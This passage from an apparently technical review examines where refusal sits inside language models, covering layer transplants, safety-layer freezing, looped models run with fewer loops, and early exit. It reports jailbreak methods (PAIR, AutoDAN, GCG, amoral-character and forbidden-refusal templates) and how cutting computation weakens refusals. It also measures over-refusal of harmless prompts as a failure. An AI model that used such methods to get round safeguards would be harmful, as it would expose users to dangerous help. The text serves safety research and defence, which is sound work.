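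Adding more blocks didn't always help. On TwinPrompt, refusals in the Qwen pair rose from 7 with one block to 24 with six, then fell to 19 with all seven. Five of the six searches had at least one such drop, and Zong and colleagues conclude that the blocks interact. For example, adding the MLPs of layers 20 to 23 in the Llama pair cut refusals on SGXSTest from 8 to 4. On TwinPrompt, the search added them last, and refusals rose from 12 to 21, the largest single gain in that search. The order in which a greedy search picks blocks is therefore a poor ranking of their importance.

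Some of the smaller drops may be chance, because the models sampled their words with some randomness (a temperature of 0.6). Once all seven donor blocks are in the Qwen recipient, the weights are identical whatever order the blocks went in. Yet the full set wrongly refused 3 of 30 harmless prompts for two of the orders and 6 for the third. Zong and colleagues also chose each combination by its score on the same prompts they used to report its performance, which makes the intermediate combinations look better than they probably would on new prompts.

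In the larger check, adding the seventh and last block, layers 0 to 3, lowered refusals of harmful prompts from 64 to 61, a drop that chance could easily explain. A separate search on the harmless prompts added the blocks in a different order, ending with layers 16 to 19, which raised wrongful refusals from 23 to 33. Because the two searches added different blocks last, they don't show that any one set of six does better than all seven on both harmful and harmless prompts.

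### Safety layers and the effect of freezing them

The idea that a band of middle layers holds a model's safety goes back at least to *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), which looked for such a band in four chat models. The first of its method's two steps uses pairs of ordinary requests, and pairs of one ordinary and one malicious request. At each layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the two hidden states in each pair and averages the results for each type of pair. The two averages are almost the same in the earliest layers and begin to separate where the model starts to treat malicious requests differently.

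The second step tries to find the exact boundaries by scaling the weights of a candidate range of layers up or down and counting how many harmless requests the model then refuses. It assumes that scaling the safety layers will affect this number most. Baek's slide presentation of the paper lists the final ranges as layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7b-chat and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini, each of which has 32 layers, and 6 to 11 in Gemma-2b-it, which has 18.

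Fine-tuning a chat model on new data can weaken its refusals even when the data are harmless. The paper's remedy, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning, keeps the weights of the safety layers fixed and trains the rest. It preserved much more of the models' safety than full fine-tuning did, maintained performance on the new task, and took less computation. Unlike the cosine test, this result is evidence about weights. But freezing any set of layers limits how much a model can change, so the result shows that the middle layers are special only if freezing them preserves more safety than freezing equally many layers elsewhere.

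In a later study of wrongful refusals, *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the cosine test on one of these four models and two others. They sampled 500 pairs of each type for Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In all three, the gap between the averages was close to zero in the earliest layers, grew steeply from the middle layers and then levelled off. The researchers did not repeat the freezing experiment.

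The cosine similarity test doesn't establish Zhang and colleagues' inference that the lowest layers cannot identify malicious content. Cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so a small difference that a probe could easily read may barely change it. If ordinary requests have the state (10, 0) and malicious ones (10, 1), a probe can separate them perfectly using the second number, yet their cosine similarity is 0.995. This would explain why probes find information about harm in earlier layers than the cosine test does. The ordinary requests also came from a general instruction dataset and the malicious ones from jailbreak attacks, so part of the gap between them may reflect differences in topic or style.

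Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, re-tested the original method on the same four models. The cosine step gave consistent results across ten sets of prompts, but they could not reproduce the scaling step's results or identify a unique range of layers using three sets of prompts. So the evidence for a transition somewhere in the middle is much better than the evidence for exact boundaries such as 6 and 12.

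They also examined methods that look for smaller safety regions, made up of individual weights or neurons. For each method, they found a region with each of ten prompt sets and measured overlap by dividing the size of the ten regions' intersection by the size of their union. An overlap of 1 would mean that the choice of prompts made no difference. For neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the overlap was 0.62, but it fell to 0.16 after they removed neurons that also mattered for ordinary requests. Much of the overlap evidently came from neurons that the model uses for language in general.

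Findings on freezing also conflict. Li and colleagues cite two studies, including the safety-layers paper, in which freezing safety regions protected a model during fine-tuning, and one by Wei and colleagues (2024) in which it did not. The two successful studies froze whole layers or neurons, whereas Wei and colleagues froze a scattered set of individual weights, which fine-tuning may bypass more easily. Li and colleagues suggest that other neurons could take over the function of frozen ones.

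Freezing the middle layers can also fail to preserve refusals, because fine-tuning can still change the input they get from the layers below, or make the layers above stop responding to their output. When freezing does preserve refusals, it is because fine-tuning left the other layers' part in refusal intact, which training on different data might not do. This also matters for layer-specific editing, a defence that confines its weight changes to chosen layers.

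### Do middle weights prepare what late layers write?

In most of these results, the important weights lie between about a fifth and a half of the way up the network. But Weng and colleagues found that the last quarter of the layers supplied about 64% of positive MLP refusal writing in the median chat model. Both could be right if, as in the toy example at the start of this section, weights in the middle prepare a signal that late layers turn into words.

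The best support comes from copying each half of the donor's layers separately in the Llama pair. When Zong and colleagues copied only the first half, the hybrid recovered 18 of 30 refusals on TwinPrompt and 10 of 30 on AdvBench, even though layers 16 to 31 still had the recipient's weights. Late layers without the donor's safety training could therefore produce a refusal once they received the right signal. Copying only the second half recovered no refusals on either benchmark.

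Activation experiments on Llama-3.1-8B support the same conclusion. Weng and colleagues swapped attention updates between harmful and harmless requests at layers 10 to 17, which shifted the model's preference for refusal words. Resetting the MLP updates at two later layers, 22 and 23, removed 26.5% of that shift. Across models, swapping the attention update at a single layer had little consistent effect on that layer's MLP update, so the MLP response probably builds up over several later layers.

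The 64% figure also overstates the conflict for this model. When Weng and colleagues gave it plain text without a chat template, only 23% of its refusal writing fell in the last quarter.

The Qwen pair fits this pattern less well. Transplanting the donor's second half alone recovered 44 of 100 refusals, while the first half alone recovered only 24. After layers 8 to 11, the greedy search on these 100 prompts added layers 16 to 19, then 20 to 23, then 24 to 27, and refusals rose from 13 to 52. The recipient's early layers presumably detected harm already, but its later layers needed new weights to act on it. In this pair, safety training seems to have given the later layers a new ability, so they do more than translate a signal from the middle layers.

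Two pairs aren't enough to explain the difference. The pairs differ in architecture and safety data, and the Qwen models reason in writing before they answer, which lets late layers influence early ones through the text.

Measuring refusal writing inside the hybrids would test the explanation directly. If the middle weights prepare the signal, a Llama recipient with the donor's first half should show stronger refusal writing in its late MLPs, even though their weights are unchanged. If refusal writing increased only in the transplanted layers, the explanation would be wrong. Zong and colleagues plan to measure activations, but so far they have results only for the models' answers.

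It would also help to run a transplant in the opposite direction, putting the recipient's layers 8 to 11 into the donor. All of their transplants put safety-trained weights into a model that lacked them, which shows what can restore refusals but not what a safe model needs to keep refusing. If the donor still refused after the reverse transplant, those layers would be only one of several places that can support refusal, and freezing them would protect less than the greedy searches suggest.

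## Looped language models run with fewer loops

Whoever serves a looped model chooses how many times it runs its block of layers, so they can stop it early by changing a setting. The weights stay the same, so researchers can test how much computation a refusal needs without altering the model the way transplants and fine-tuning do.

### How the loop works

A looped model keeps a hidden state for each token and updates it with one shared block of layers, f:

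hₖ₊₁ = f(hₖ, x), for k = 0, 1, …, r − 1

Here k indexes loops instead of layers, x is the input and r is the total number of loops. After the last loop, the output head converts hᵣ into probabilities for the next token.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, which runs its whole stack of layers four times. The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers, so four loops amount to 96 layer applications. The 2.6-billion-parameter version has 48 layers. Each size also comes as a "Thinking" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

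Huginn-0125, with 3.5 billion parameters, loops only its middle four layers. Two layers before them process the prompt, and two after them produce the output. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the difference in behaviour between the Ouro and Huginn families to how the prompt enters the loop. Ouro uses the prompt as the starting state, and later loops can use only the prompt information that remains in that state, so the prompt term x drops out of the equation. Huginn starts from random noise and receives the prompt again at every loop. Its developers also varied the number of loops during training, with an average of 32, so the model learned to reach an answer from different starting points and at different depths.

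Ouro's training used a fixed four loops but scored the model's predictions after each one, which helps explain why it can still write readable text when it stops early. Some other looped models can't do this. *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) reports that when Nanbeige-4.2-3B, a two-loop model, was run for a single loop, its text became degenerate and its scores fell to zero.

Ouro can also decide for itself when to stop. After each loop, a small component called the exit gate estimates the probability λ of stopping there. The chance of having stopped by loop n is

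1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

and the model stops at the first loop where this reaches a threshold that the operator sets. If λ₁ is 0.2 and λ₂ is 0.5, the chance is 0.2 after one loop and 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 after two. With a threshold of 0.5, the model stops after the second loop.

### Why an operator would run fewer loops

Looped models are run with fewer loops mainly because each loop adds serving time. *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a serving system incurs every per-layer overhead again on each loop. Generating one token with Ouro-1.4B at four loops took 5,689 separate GPU operations, most of them small. Letting different tokens stop at different depths is also practical. The serving method in *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) achieves most of the speed-up possible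 from early exits.

The last loops often add little accuracy. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the 1.4B base model scored 41% with one loop, 60% with two, 66.7% with three and 67.5% with four. Extra loops help more on harder problems. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking scored 25% with two loops and 46% with four on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) did not include the Thinking models with two loops in its tests because they gave too many repetitive answers on some difficult tasks. An operator handling simple requests could still reasonably choose two or three loops.

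### The first safety measurement

Zhu and colleagues also tested Ouro's safety at one to eight loops, using 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark. GPT-4o scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The answers became safer with more loops, even beyond the four used in training, where accuracy on ordinary benchmarks had begun to fall. At four loops, only 0.9% of answers from the 1.4B Thinking model and 0.3% from the 2.6B one received the worst score.

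To find out why, Zhu and colleagues plotted the model's hidden states for 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions that all began "How to". They used principal component analysis, which keeps only the few directions along which the states differ most. The two groups moved apart as the number of loops increased, and most unsafe answers came from questions near the boundary between them. They suggest that with few loops the model has trouble telling harmful questions from harmless ones.

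The plot is weak evidence for that. As with the cosine test for safety layers, a difference that a probe could easily detect may be too small to see in the plot. The benchmark also contains only harmful requests, so it can't show whether a model with more loops is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just refuses more of everything.

### Measuring refusal at each depth

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, gave Ouro 260 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones, including 100 of each that share topics. They used a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, to label whether each answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal, and supplemented it with a search for phrases such as "I cannot". Their main measure, the refusal gap, is how much more often the model refuses harmful prompts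 than harmless ones, in percentage points. They also report harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that receive real, on-topic help.

Looped models run with few loops sometimes write broken text, which a classifier can mislabel as compliance. When asked how to get round plagiarism detectors, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking with one loop repeated the word "bypassing" and then wrote ".com" more than 180 times, and the classifier labelled this harmful compliance. Azizi and colleagues dropped any answer in which more than 25% of the three-word sequences repeated earlier ones, or more than 2% of neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. The filter made their main effect smaller. This model's refusal gap fell by 69 percentage points between four loops and one with the filter, compared with 86 without it.

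They measured refusal in four ways, because each can mislead:

- Plain generation lets the model write up to a fixed limit, but a Thinking model may use up the limit before it answers.
- Forced answers cut the reasoning short and score only the reply that follows.
- Equal-length scoring trims each prompt's answers to the shortest one that any depth produced, so that length cannot explain a difference.
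- Scoring without generation compares the probability of a sentence that begins to comply with that of a fixed refusal, and needs neither a classifier nor a text filter.

The results below use plain generation and the text filter. The last column shows how well a linear probe separated harmful from harmless prompts using the state after that loop.

| Model | Loops | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful compliance | GSM8K accuracy | Probe AUC |
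|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 66.4% | 40.0% | 27.0% | 43.3% | 0.960 |
| | 2 | 71.6% | 15.1% | 23.6% | 70.0% | 0.981 |
| | 3 | 84.6% | 12.0% | 11.7% | 71.7% | 0.983 |
| | 4 | 88.7% | 15.0% | 7.9% | 78.3% | 0.982 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 30.6% | 17.3% | 62.2% | 30.8% | 0.967 |
| | 2 | 70.5% | 6.2% | 20.5% | 69.2% | 0.987 |
| | 3 | 85.7% | 7.2% | 5.4% | 79.2% | 0.988 |
| | 4 | 87.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 77.5% | 0.986 |
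| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 59.6% | 13.3% | 34.4% | 51.7% | 0.982 |
| | 2 | 86.2% | 6.1% | 5.4% | 78.3% | 0.988 |
| | 3 | 88.1% | 6.5% | 3.8% | 78.3% | 0.988 |
| | 4 | 88.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 80.0% | 0.989 |

The most worrying results are for the two smaller models at two loops. With half its loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking still solved 69.2% of GSM8K's grade-school maths problems, against 77.5% at full depth, and nearly all its answers were coherent. An operator who checked only accuracy might well accept that drop and miss the rise in harmful compliance from 3.8% to 20.5%. The larger Thinking model lost almost nothing at two loops. At one loop, its harmful compliance rose tenfold, but it also lost about a third of its accuracy, which an ordinary quality test would catch.

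The size of the increase depends on the measurement. When Azizi and colleagues sampled words with some randomness instead of always taking the most likely one, compliance was 21.0% at two loops and 6.8% at four, a threefold increase instead of a fivefold one. Using a larger version of the classifier lowered the one-loop figure for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking from 34.4% to 20.4%. Some of the answers also had little detail. When a user asked this model how to commit insider trading, its one-loop reasoning included that this was illegal, and its reply gave three generic steps between warnings not to follow them.

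The three measurements that generate text agreed to within 3.5 percentage points at two loops or more. The fourth, which compares the probabilities of a complying sentence and a refusal, gave less consistent results. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the complying sentence was more probable on 40.5% of harmful prompts at four loops and 70.0% at two, while the figure for harmless prompts stayed at 76%. This is strong evidence that running fewer loops weakens refusal, because broken text can't affect the measurement. In Ouro-1.4B, however, the complying sentence was more probable on 89.5% of harmful prompts at full depth, even though the model refuses most of them, and only the size of the preference changed with depth. In Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the measurement showed no effect.

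Azizi and colleagues conclude that running fewer loops harms refusal more than any other ability they measured. At one loop, the refusal gap had fallen proportionally further than GSM8K accuracy in all three models, but the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero only for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. At two loops, this model kept 78% of its refusal gap and 89% of its GSM8K accuracy, but only 54% of the AIME score that Zhu and colleagues measured. So refusal is more fragile than easy arithmetic and probably less fragile than competition mathematics. Unlike Ouro, ordinary models with layers removed lost GSM8K accuracy before refusal.

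### What the later loops add

A failure to detect harm doesn't explain the loss of refusal. The probe's AUC for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking was 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four. One loop is already 24 layers, about as many as some complete models have, which makes the high AUC after one loop less surprising. The later loops seem mainly to help the model use this information.

To find the missing step, Azizi and colleagues computed the refusal direction after each loop, using prompts the model refused and prompts it answered, and compared it with the direction after the final loop. After one loop, the cosine similarity was 0.412 in Ouro-1.4B, 0.486 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 0.842 in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. On their account, the early state contains the information, but not yet along the direction that leads to a refusal.

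The larger model fits this pattern, with the most settled direction and the most surviving refusal. The two smaller models don't, because Ouro-1.4B-Thinking has a slightly more settled direction than Ouro-1.4B but kept less of its refusal gap at one loop (16% versus 36%).

Two interventions test the account more directly. If it is correct, removing the final refusal direction at four loops should stop refusals, and adding it at one loop should restore them for harmful prompts only.

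| Model | Harmful prompts refused at four loops, before → after removal | Refusal gap at one loop, before → after addition |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 95% → 13% | −10 → −5 points |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 98% → 75% | −17 → +22 points |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 95% → 89% | +35 → +37 points |

Removal nearly eliminated refusal in Ouro-1.4B but left most of it in the Thinking models, so their refusals must also depend on something else, possibly the written reasoning.

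Adding the direction worked as predicted only in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 32% to 91%, and refusals of harmless ones from 49% to 69%, so the harmful rate minus the harmless rate went from −17 to 22 points. Adding a random direction of the same length also raised this difference, from −17 to −5 points, so roughly a third of the improvement was not specific to refusal. In the other two models, adding the direction raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts by similar amounts and did not restore the models' ability to refuse harmful prompts selectively. No model showed the predicted result on both tests. The refusal direction is clearly involved, but the fact that it settles late can't be the whole explanation.

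Olszowiec and colleagues recorded Ouro's most likely next word after every loop, on prompts that included harmful requests. For at least three-quarters of the words in its answers, the first loop's choice was already final. They took these readings along answers the model had already written, and once an answer has begun "I'm sorry", most of what follows is easy to predict. If the later loops matter mostly for the opening words, running fewer of them could change whether Ouro refuses or helps, even though they rarely change its choice of next word after that.

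### Two repairs without retraining

Azizi and colleagues found that Ouro's exit gate doesn't run meaningfully more loops on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Across all models and thresholds, the average stopping point for harmful prompts was at most 0.058 of a loop later. If the gate did run more loops on harmful prompts, it would protect the model by itself.

They count the gate as a failed repair, but their figures for one model, Ouro-1.4B, are more favourable. At its lowest threshold, the gate used 46% of full computation and kept a refusal gap of 70 points, compared with 71 at full depth. Stopping every answer at a fixed depth would have given about 47 points for the same computation. The gate can evidently allocate loops usefully without giving harmful prompts more of them on average. It did not help the two Thinking models in this way.

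The other repair chooses a number of loops for each request. Azizi and colleagues simulated a router that assigns one depth to all harmful prompts and another to the rest. It did little better than a fixed depth, even with perfect labels for which prompts were harmful, which no real router would have. A second simulation used the outcomes at every depth to pick the best one for each prompt, and reached a gap of 90 points in Ouro-1.4B with an average of only 1.5 loops. That figure is inflated because the method amounts to making up to four attempts at each prompt and counting the best. Still, the result shows that prompts differ in how many loops they need, and that harmfulness doesn't predict that number.

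A looped model can also save time without giving up the last loop. Zhu and colleagues propose drafting several words with an early loop and having the full model accept or reject them. Because the final loop checks every word, the model should still refuse harmful requests. They also suggest screening the drafts for safety before the user sees anything. That would be less reliable, since an early loop may comply where the full model would have refused.

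### Safety training at random depths

Safety training normally adjusts the answer after the last loop. Because the loops share weights, this also changes the earlier loops, though not necessarily in a useful way. Azizi and colleagues compared three ways of training Ouro-1.4B on the same 1,200 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 1,200 ordinary examples. One applied the loss to the final loop, one to a mixture of loops weighted by the exit gate, and one to a single loop picked at random for each example. They trained only a small set of added weights and froze the original ones.

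Each cell gives harmful compliance, followed by the share of harmless prompts refused.

| Training | 1 loop | 2 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 27.0%, 40.0% | 23.6%, 15.1% | 7.9%, 15.0% |
| Final loop | 0.9%, 86.5% | 1.2%, 44.9% | 0.4%, 23.6% |
| Exit-gate mixture | 0.9%, 92.6% | 1.2%, 37.3% | 1.2%, 23.6% |
| Random loop | 0.8%, 58.5% | 1.2%, 27.5% | 1.5%, 17.6% |

All three methods nearly eliminated harmful compliance at every depth, but they differed in how often the model refused harmless prompts. With one loop, the model trained at the final loop refused 86.5% of them. Random-loop training lowered this to 58.5%, which is still too high for the model to be usable. With two loops, the more realistic setting, the model trained with random loops refused 27.5%, nearly twice the released model's rate.

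Repeating the training with three random seeds confirmed the advantage of random-loop training at one loop, where the refusal gap averaged 43 points, against 7 for final-loop training. At two loops the averages were 69 and 61, and the ranges overlapped. Full-depth GSM8K accuracy averaged 75.0% over the three random-loop runs, against 78.3% for the released model. The difference is four problems on a test of only 120, so any loss in accuracy is small.

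Azizi and colleagues also tested Huginn-0125, which they first trained to refuse at its final loop because the released model has little safety behaviour. Harmful compliance was then 3.1% at both 32 and 16 loops, 4.0% at 8 and 19.4% at 4. Running Huginn with a quarter of its loops therefore barely reduced its safety, whereas halving the loops made the smaller Ouro models less safe. This may be because Huginn was originally trained with varying numbers of loops. Olszowiec and colleagues found that Huginn achieves 95% of its improvement in next-word prediction by loop 8 to 10.

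Random-loop training kept Huginn's compliance with harmful prompts at or below 4% at every loop count, but it didn't always improve the model's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. With one loop, the model refused both kinds at nearly the same rate. With four or more loops, the gap between the two refusal rates was 4 to 7 percentage points smaller than after final-loop training.

### When more loops make attacks easier

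Plain harmful requests are the easiest kind to refuse. In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the two standard Ouro models, which lack the Thinking training, on requests disguised using PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG, the last of which searches for a string of characters to append to the request. They built separate attacks against the model at one, two, three and four loops, then tried each attack at all four loop counts. A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful.

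The table shows the attack success rate for the released models and for versions with SafeBridge, a training method that Wang and colleagues propose.

| Model | Requests | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | Plain | 25.9% | 39.3% | 26.9% | 24.4% |
| | Disguised | 29.9% | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| Ouro-1.4B with SafeBridge | Plain | 15.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
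| | Disguised | 12.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Ouro-2.6B | Plain | 41.1% | 21.7% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| | Disguised | 48.1% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 71.5% |
| Ouro-2.6B with SafeBridge | Plain | 16.7% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| | Disguised | 14.1% | 7.7% | 9.4% | 8.3% |

In the released Ouro-1.4B, disguised requests succeeded twice as often with four loops as with one. Attacks built for one number of loops could also work at another. When an attacker tried PAIR prompts built for each of the four loop counts, and a request counted as a success if any one of them worked, the attack succeeded on 75% of requests to the smaller model and 98% to the larger.

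Standard safety training, applied at the fourth loop, reduced attack success in Ouro-1.4B but left it very uneven across loop counts. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, disguised requests succeeded 2.7% of the time at two loops and 35.4% at four. The low figure partly reflects over-caution, since at two loops the model also refused 63% of the harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark.

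The high figure may be inflated too. Before DPO, Wang and colleagues trained the model to summarise its intended answer and then check whether it was safe. In one of their transcripts, a four-loop model trained by the same procedure outlines how to steal health records, judges the outline unsafe and refuses, but the classifier counted this as a successful attack.

### How SafeBridge works

SafeBridge gives each loop some control of its own. After every layer in loops two to four, it rescales and shifts the output u with learned vectors a and b that belong to that layer and loop:

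z = u × (1 + tanh(a)) + b

Both vectors start at zero, so z initially equals u. SafeBridge also adds a learned proportion of loop two's output state to later states, because earlier training had left loop two relatively safe. In Ouro-1.4B, this bridge feeds loops three and four. These additions increase the model's parameter count by only about 0.02%, though training also updates the original weights.

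Each training example is a pair of answers with the preferred one marked. Each answer also has a label, η, which is +1 if the answer is safe and −1 if it is not. Let r be the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. SafeBridge computes q = 0.1 × η × r and adds a penalty of log(1 + e^(1−q)) to the usual preference loss. If an answer's log-probability has risen by 10, the penalty is 0.69 for a safe answer (q = 1) and 2.13 for an unsafe one (q = −1).

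Half of the main loss is an average over loops two to four, and the other half gives most weight to whichever loop performs worst. Another term penalizes drops in an answer's safety score from one loop to the next.

Averaged over every attack and depth, SafeBridge cut attack success from 50.44% to 4.56% in Ouro-1.4B and from 65.66% to 9.85% in Ouro-2.6B, and slightly improved accuracy at four loops. Wang and colleagues built their attacks once for each model size and reused them on every trained version. The results therefore show that SafeBridge stops most old attacks, but an attacker who searched for new prompts against it would probably do better.

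SafeBridge also made the smaller model refuse more harmless prompts at two loops. It refused 51.6% of those in XSTest, compared with 7.6% for the released version. At four loops, the rates were 6% and 10%, respectively. The first loop, which SafeBridge doesn't train directly, remained the least safe.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The two sets of results mostly agree on plain requests. In both, Ouro-1.4B gives fewer harmful answers at four loops than at two. Ouro-2.6B's harmful compliance in an equal-length test by Azizi and colleagues was 36% at one loop, 9% at two and 12% at three, and the table above shows the same dip at two loops. The absolute rates differ considerably, as expected with different prompts and classifiers.

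The two studies disagree about disguised requests, and the effect of reducing the loops seems to depend on the disguise. Azizi and colleagues tried fixed templates on the released Ouro-1.4B, which Wang and colleagues also tested. When the template forbade the usual words of refusal, the model complied with 15% of harmful requests at four loops and up to 35% with fewer. When it asked the model to play an amoral character, compliance was 70% at four loops and at most 72% at any number of loops. In contrast, the automatically optimised attacks that Wang and colleagues used on the same model became less effective with fewer loops.

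That last result may partly reflect competence. An attack counts as a success only if the model understands a disguised request and writes a usable answer. With one loop, Ouro-1.4B often can't do this, and the text filter of Azizi and colleagues rejected 41% of its answers to harmful prompts. Transfer of attacks between depths may also contribute. The refusal direction after three loops is almost identical to the final one (cosine similarity 0.98) but differs greatly from the direction after one loop. If attacks transfer best between similar depths, the deeper settings are vulnerable to more of the attacks included in the average. Neither explanation makes the deeper model safe, because users who run all four loops still face the higher rate.

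The results on training look harder to reconcile. Wang and colleagues also tested LoopDPO, which averages the DPO loss over all four loops, and found it no better than ordinary DPO (21.9% overall attack success against 21.1% in Ouro-1.4B). Yet picking a loop at random, which worked for Azizi and colleagues, gives the same loss on average. If ℓ₁ to ℓ₄ are the losses at the four loops, the expected loss is

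(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ + ℓ₄) / 4

which is exactly the average in LoopDPO. The treatment of depth therefore can't explain the different outcomes.

The training signal is a more likely cause. Azizi and colleagues trained directly on refusals. LoopDPO was trained only on which of two answers was better, and in 44% of its pairs both answers were unsafe, so it often learned to favour one harmful answer over another. Removing the safety-label penalty from SafeBridge did more damage than removing any other part, raising average attack success on one benchmark from 4.4% to 20.8%. But safety labels alone weren't enough. SafeDPO, which uses them only at the fourth loop, still had an overall attack success rate of 20.9%.

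The two studies also judged success differently. Random-loop training succeeded because the model refused fewer harmless prompts at one loop, a figure Wang and colleagues don't report for LoopDPO. They judged LoopDPO by how well the model resisted attack, and random-loop training didn't beat final-loop training by that standard either. In the template tests on Ouro-1.4B, the highest harmful compliance at any depth after random-loop training was 8% for the forbidden-words template and 23% for the amoral character, compared with 6% and 16% after final-loop training. Spreading the loss over depths therefore seems to reduce over-refusal at shallow depths, but there is no evidence yet that it makes a model harder to attack.

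## Ordinary chat models read early or with layers removed

Ouro was trained to write readable text after any of its loops. Most chat models are trained to produce words only from their last layer, so they tend to write badly when they stop early or lose layers. Developers repair this by adding small trained parts or a round of extra training. The repair mostly restores the abilities it trains for, so refusal may not return unless the training includes it.

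### How a model stops partway

Early exit adds a decision to the usual process of choosing a token:

1. The model runs the token through its layers in order.
2. At each layer where it may exit, an output head turns the hidden state into a probability for every word.
3. The software computes a confidence score, often simply the highest of these probabilities.
4. If the score reaches a threshold λ, the software takes the top word and skips the remaining layers. If no layer reaches λ, the last layer decides as usual.

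Writing pₖ(w) for the probability of word w at layer k, the exit is the first layer where

max pₖ(w) ≥ λ

With λ at 0.9, a token exits at layer 20 if its most likely word has a probability of 0.55 at layer 16 and 0.93 at layer 20.

Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, barred exits in the first half of the network because the early layers were often confident in a wrong answer. In a chat model, a middle layer might confidently predict "Sure" before the layers that would change the prediction to "I cannot" have run.

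CALM (Confident Adaptive Language Modeling), introduced by Schuster and colleagues in 2022, chooses exits by confidence. According to Wynn and colleagues, CALM and similar methods set the threshold so that the average difference between the early and full-depth outputs for the same input stays small. That average can stay small even if the system stops refusing harmful requests. If such requests make up 0.5% of the calibration prompts, a system could lose every refusal and still agree with the full model on the other 99.5% of prompts.

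When a token exits early, the layers it skips also store no entries for later tokens to attend to. CALM copies the token's exit state to those layers and computes the missing entries from it, whereas SafeDepth, Li and Harris's layer-skipping method, still runs the part of each skipped layer that produces them. When Li and Harris removed this part, accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems fell from 66.6% to 0.8%. The model also gave unsafe answers to 69% of the harmful requests in one benchmark and refused 66% of the harmless ones in another. Skipping layers without producing these entries can evidently ruin refusal along with other abilities, wherever in the network refusal sits.

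LayerSkip, by Elhoushi and colleagues (2024), gives a model extra training so that its intermediate layers make better predictions. Researchers still build on LayerSkip and CALM. Wynn and colleagues, for example, used LayerSkip versions of Llama and a CALM-style T5 model. Much of the newer work skips selected layers instead of stopping early. FlexiDepth and DiffSkip, both from 2025, add a small router to an already trained model, and the router selects which parts of the model to run for each token.

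Early exit can improve answers when the prompt contains misleading material. Wynn and colleagues call such material "harmful", meaning things like worked examples with wrong labels, not dangerous requests. When the examples are wrong, a model's accuracy often peaks at a middle layer and drops in later ones. Their system exits once its confidence reaches a threshold, and if no layer reaches it, the system answers again without the context. They choose the threshold so that, on average, using the context adds no more than a set amount of error.

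On the question-answering test SQuAD 2.0, the system discarded the context for 3.0% of the misleading questions and 0.9% of the others. None of the nine tasks involves refusing a request, so the result is not evidence that early exit would help with dangerous requests.

### What human raters found in text decoded early

In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested how early decoding affects refusals. They took 169 harmful requests that Llama 2 13B had refused and 157 that Vicuna 13B had refused, and had each model answer again with the first token read from one of layers 1 to 5. Three people rated each answer as harmful, safe or not informative. Both models, especially Vicuna, gave more harmful answers than before, and both gave more uninformative ones. The raters often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.324, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

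The paper concludes that harmful information persists in the early layers after safety training. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because only the first token came from an early layer and the complete model wrote the rest. Some sample answers in the raters' instructions open with a stray fragment such as "tery." and then continue fluently. The early layer seems to have supplied little more than a random opening that displaced the "I" of "I cannot". Qi and colleagues showed that changing the first few words of an answer can be enough to get past a refusal. A control with random first tokens would have tested whether the early layer contributed harmful information or just a random opening.

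Ghandeharioun and colleagues also tried later layers, using the chat version of Llama 2 13B and 100 requests reworded to look less suspicious. The rewording had made about a tenth of the requests harmless. An automatic rater judged that the model answered 39% of them with normal decoding and 40% when exiting at layer 25 of 40, the single exit that produced the most answers, so no single exit raised the rate much.

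When the researchers counted a request as answered if any exit above layer 13 produced an answer, the figure rose to 55%. They take this as a sign that different layers guard against different attacks. But this method gives each request up to 13 chances to be answered, which would raise the figure even if all the layers were equally safe. The study doesn't show how a product would behave if it exited early on every token.

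### Drafting early and checking with the full model

LayerSkip can also exit early and still use the upper layers, through a method called self-speculative decoding. The lower layers draft several tokens, and the full model then checks them all in one pass, which is faster than generating them one at a time. If the check is exact, the answer is as likely to be a refusal as if the full model had generated it alone.

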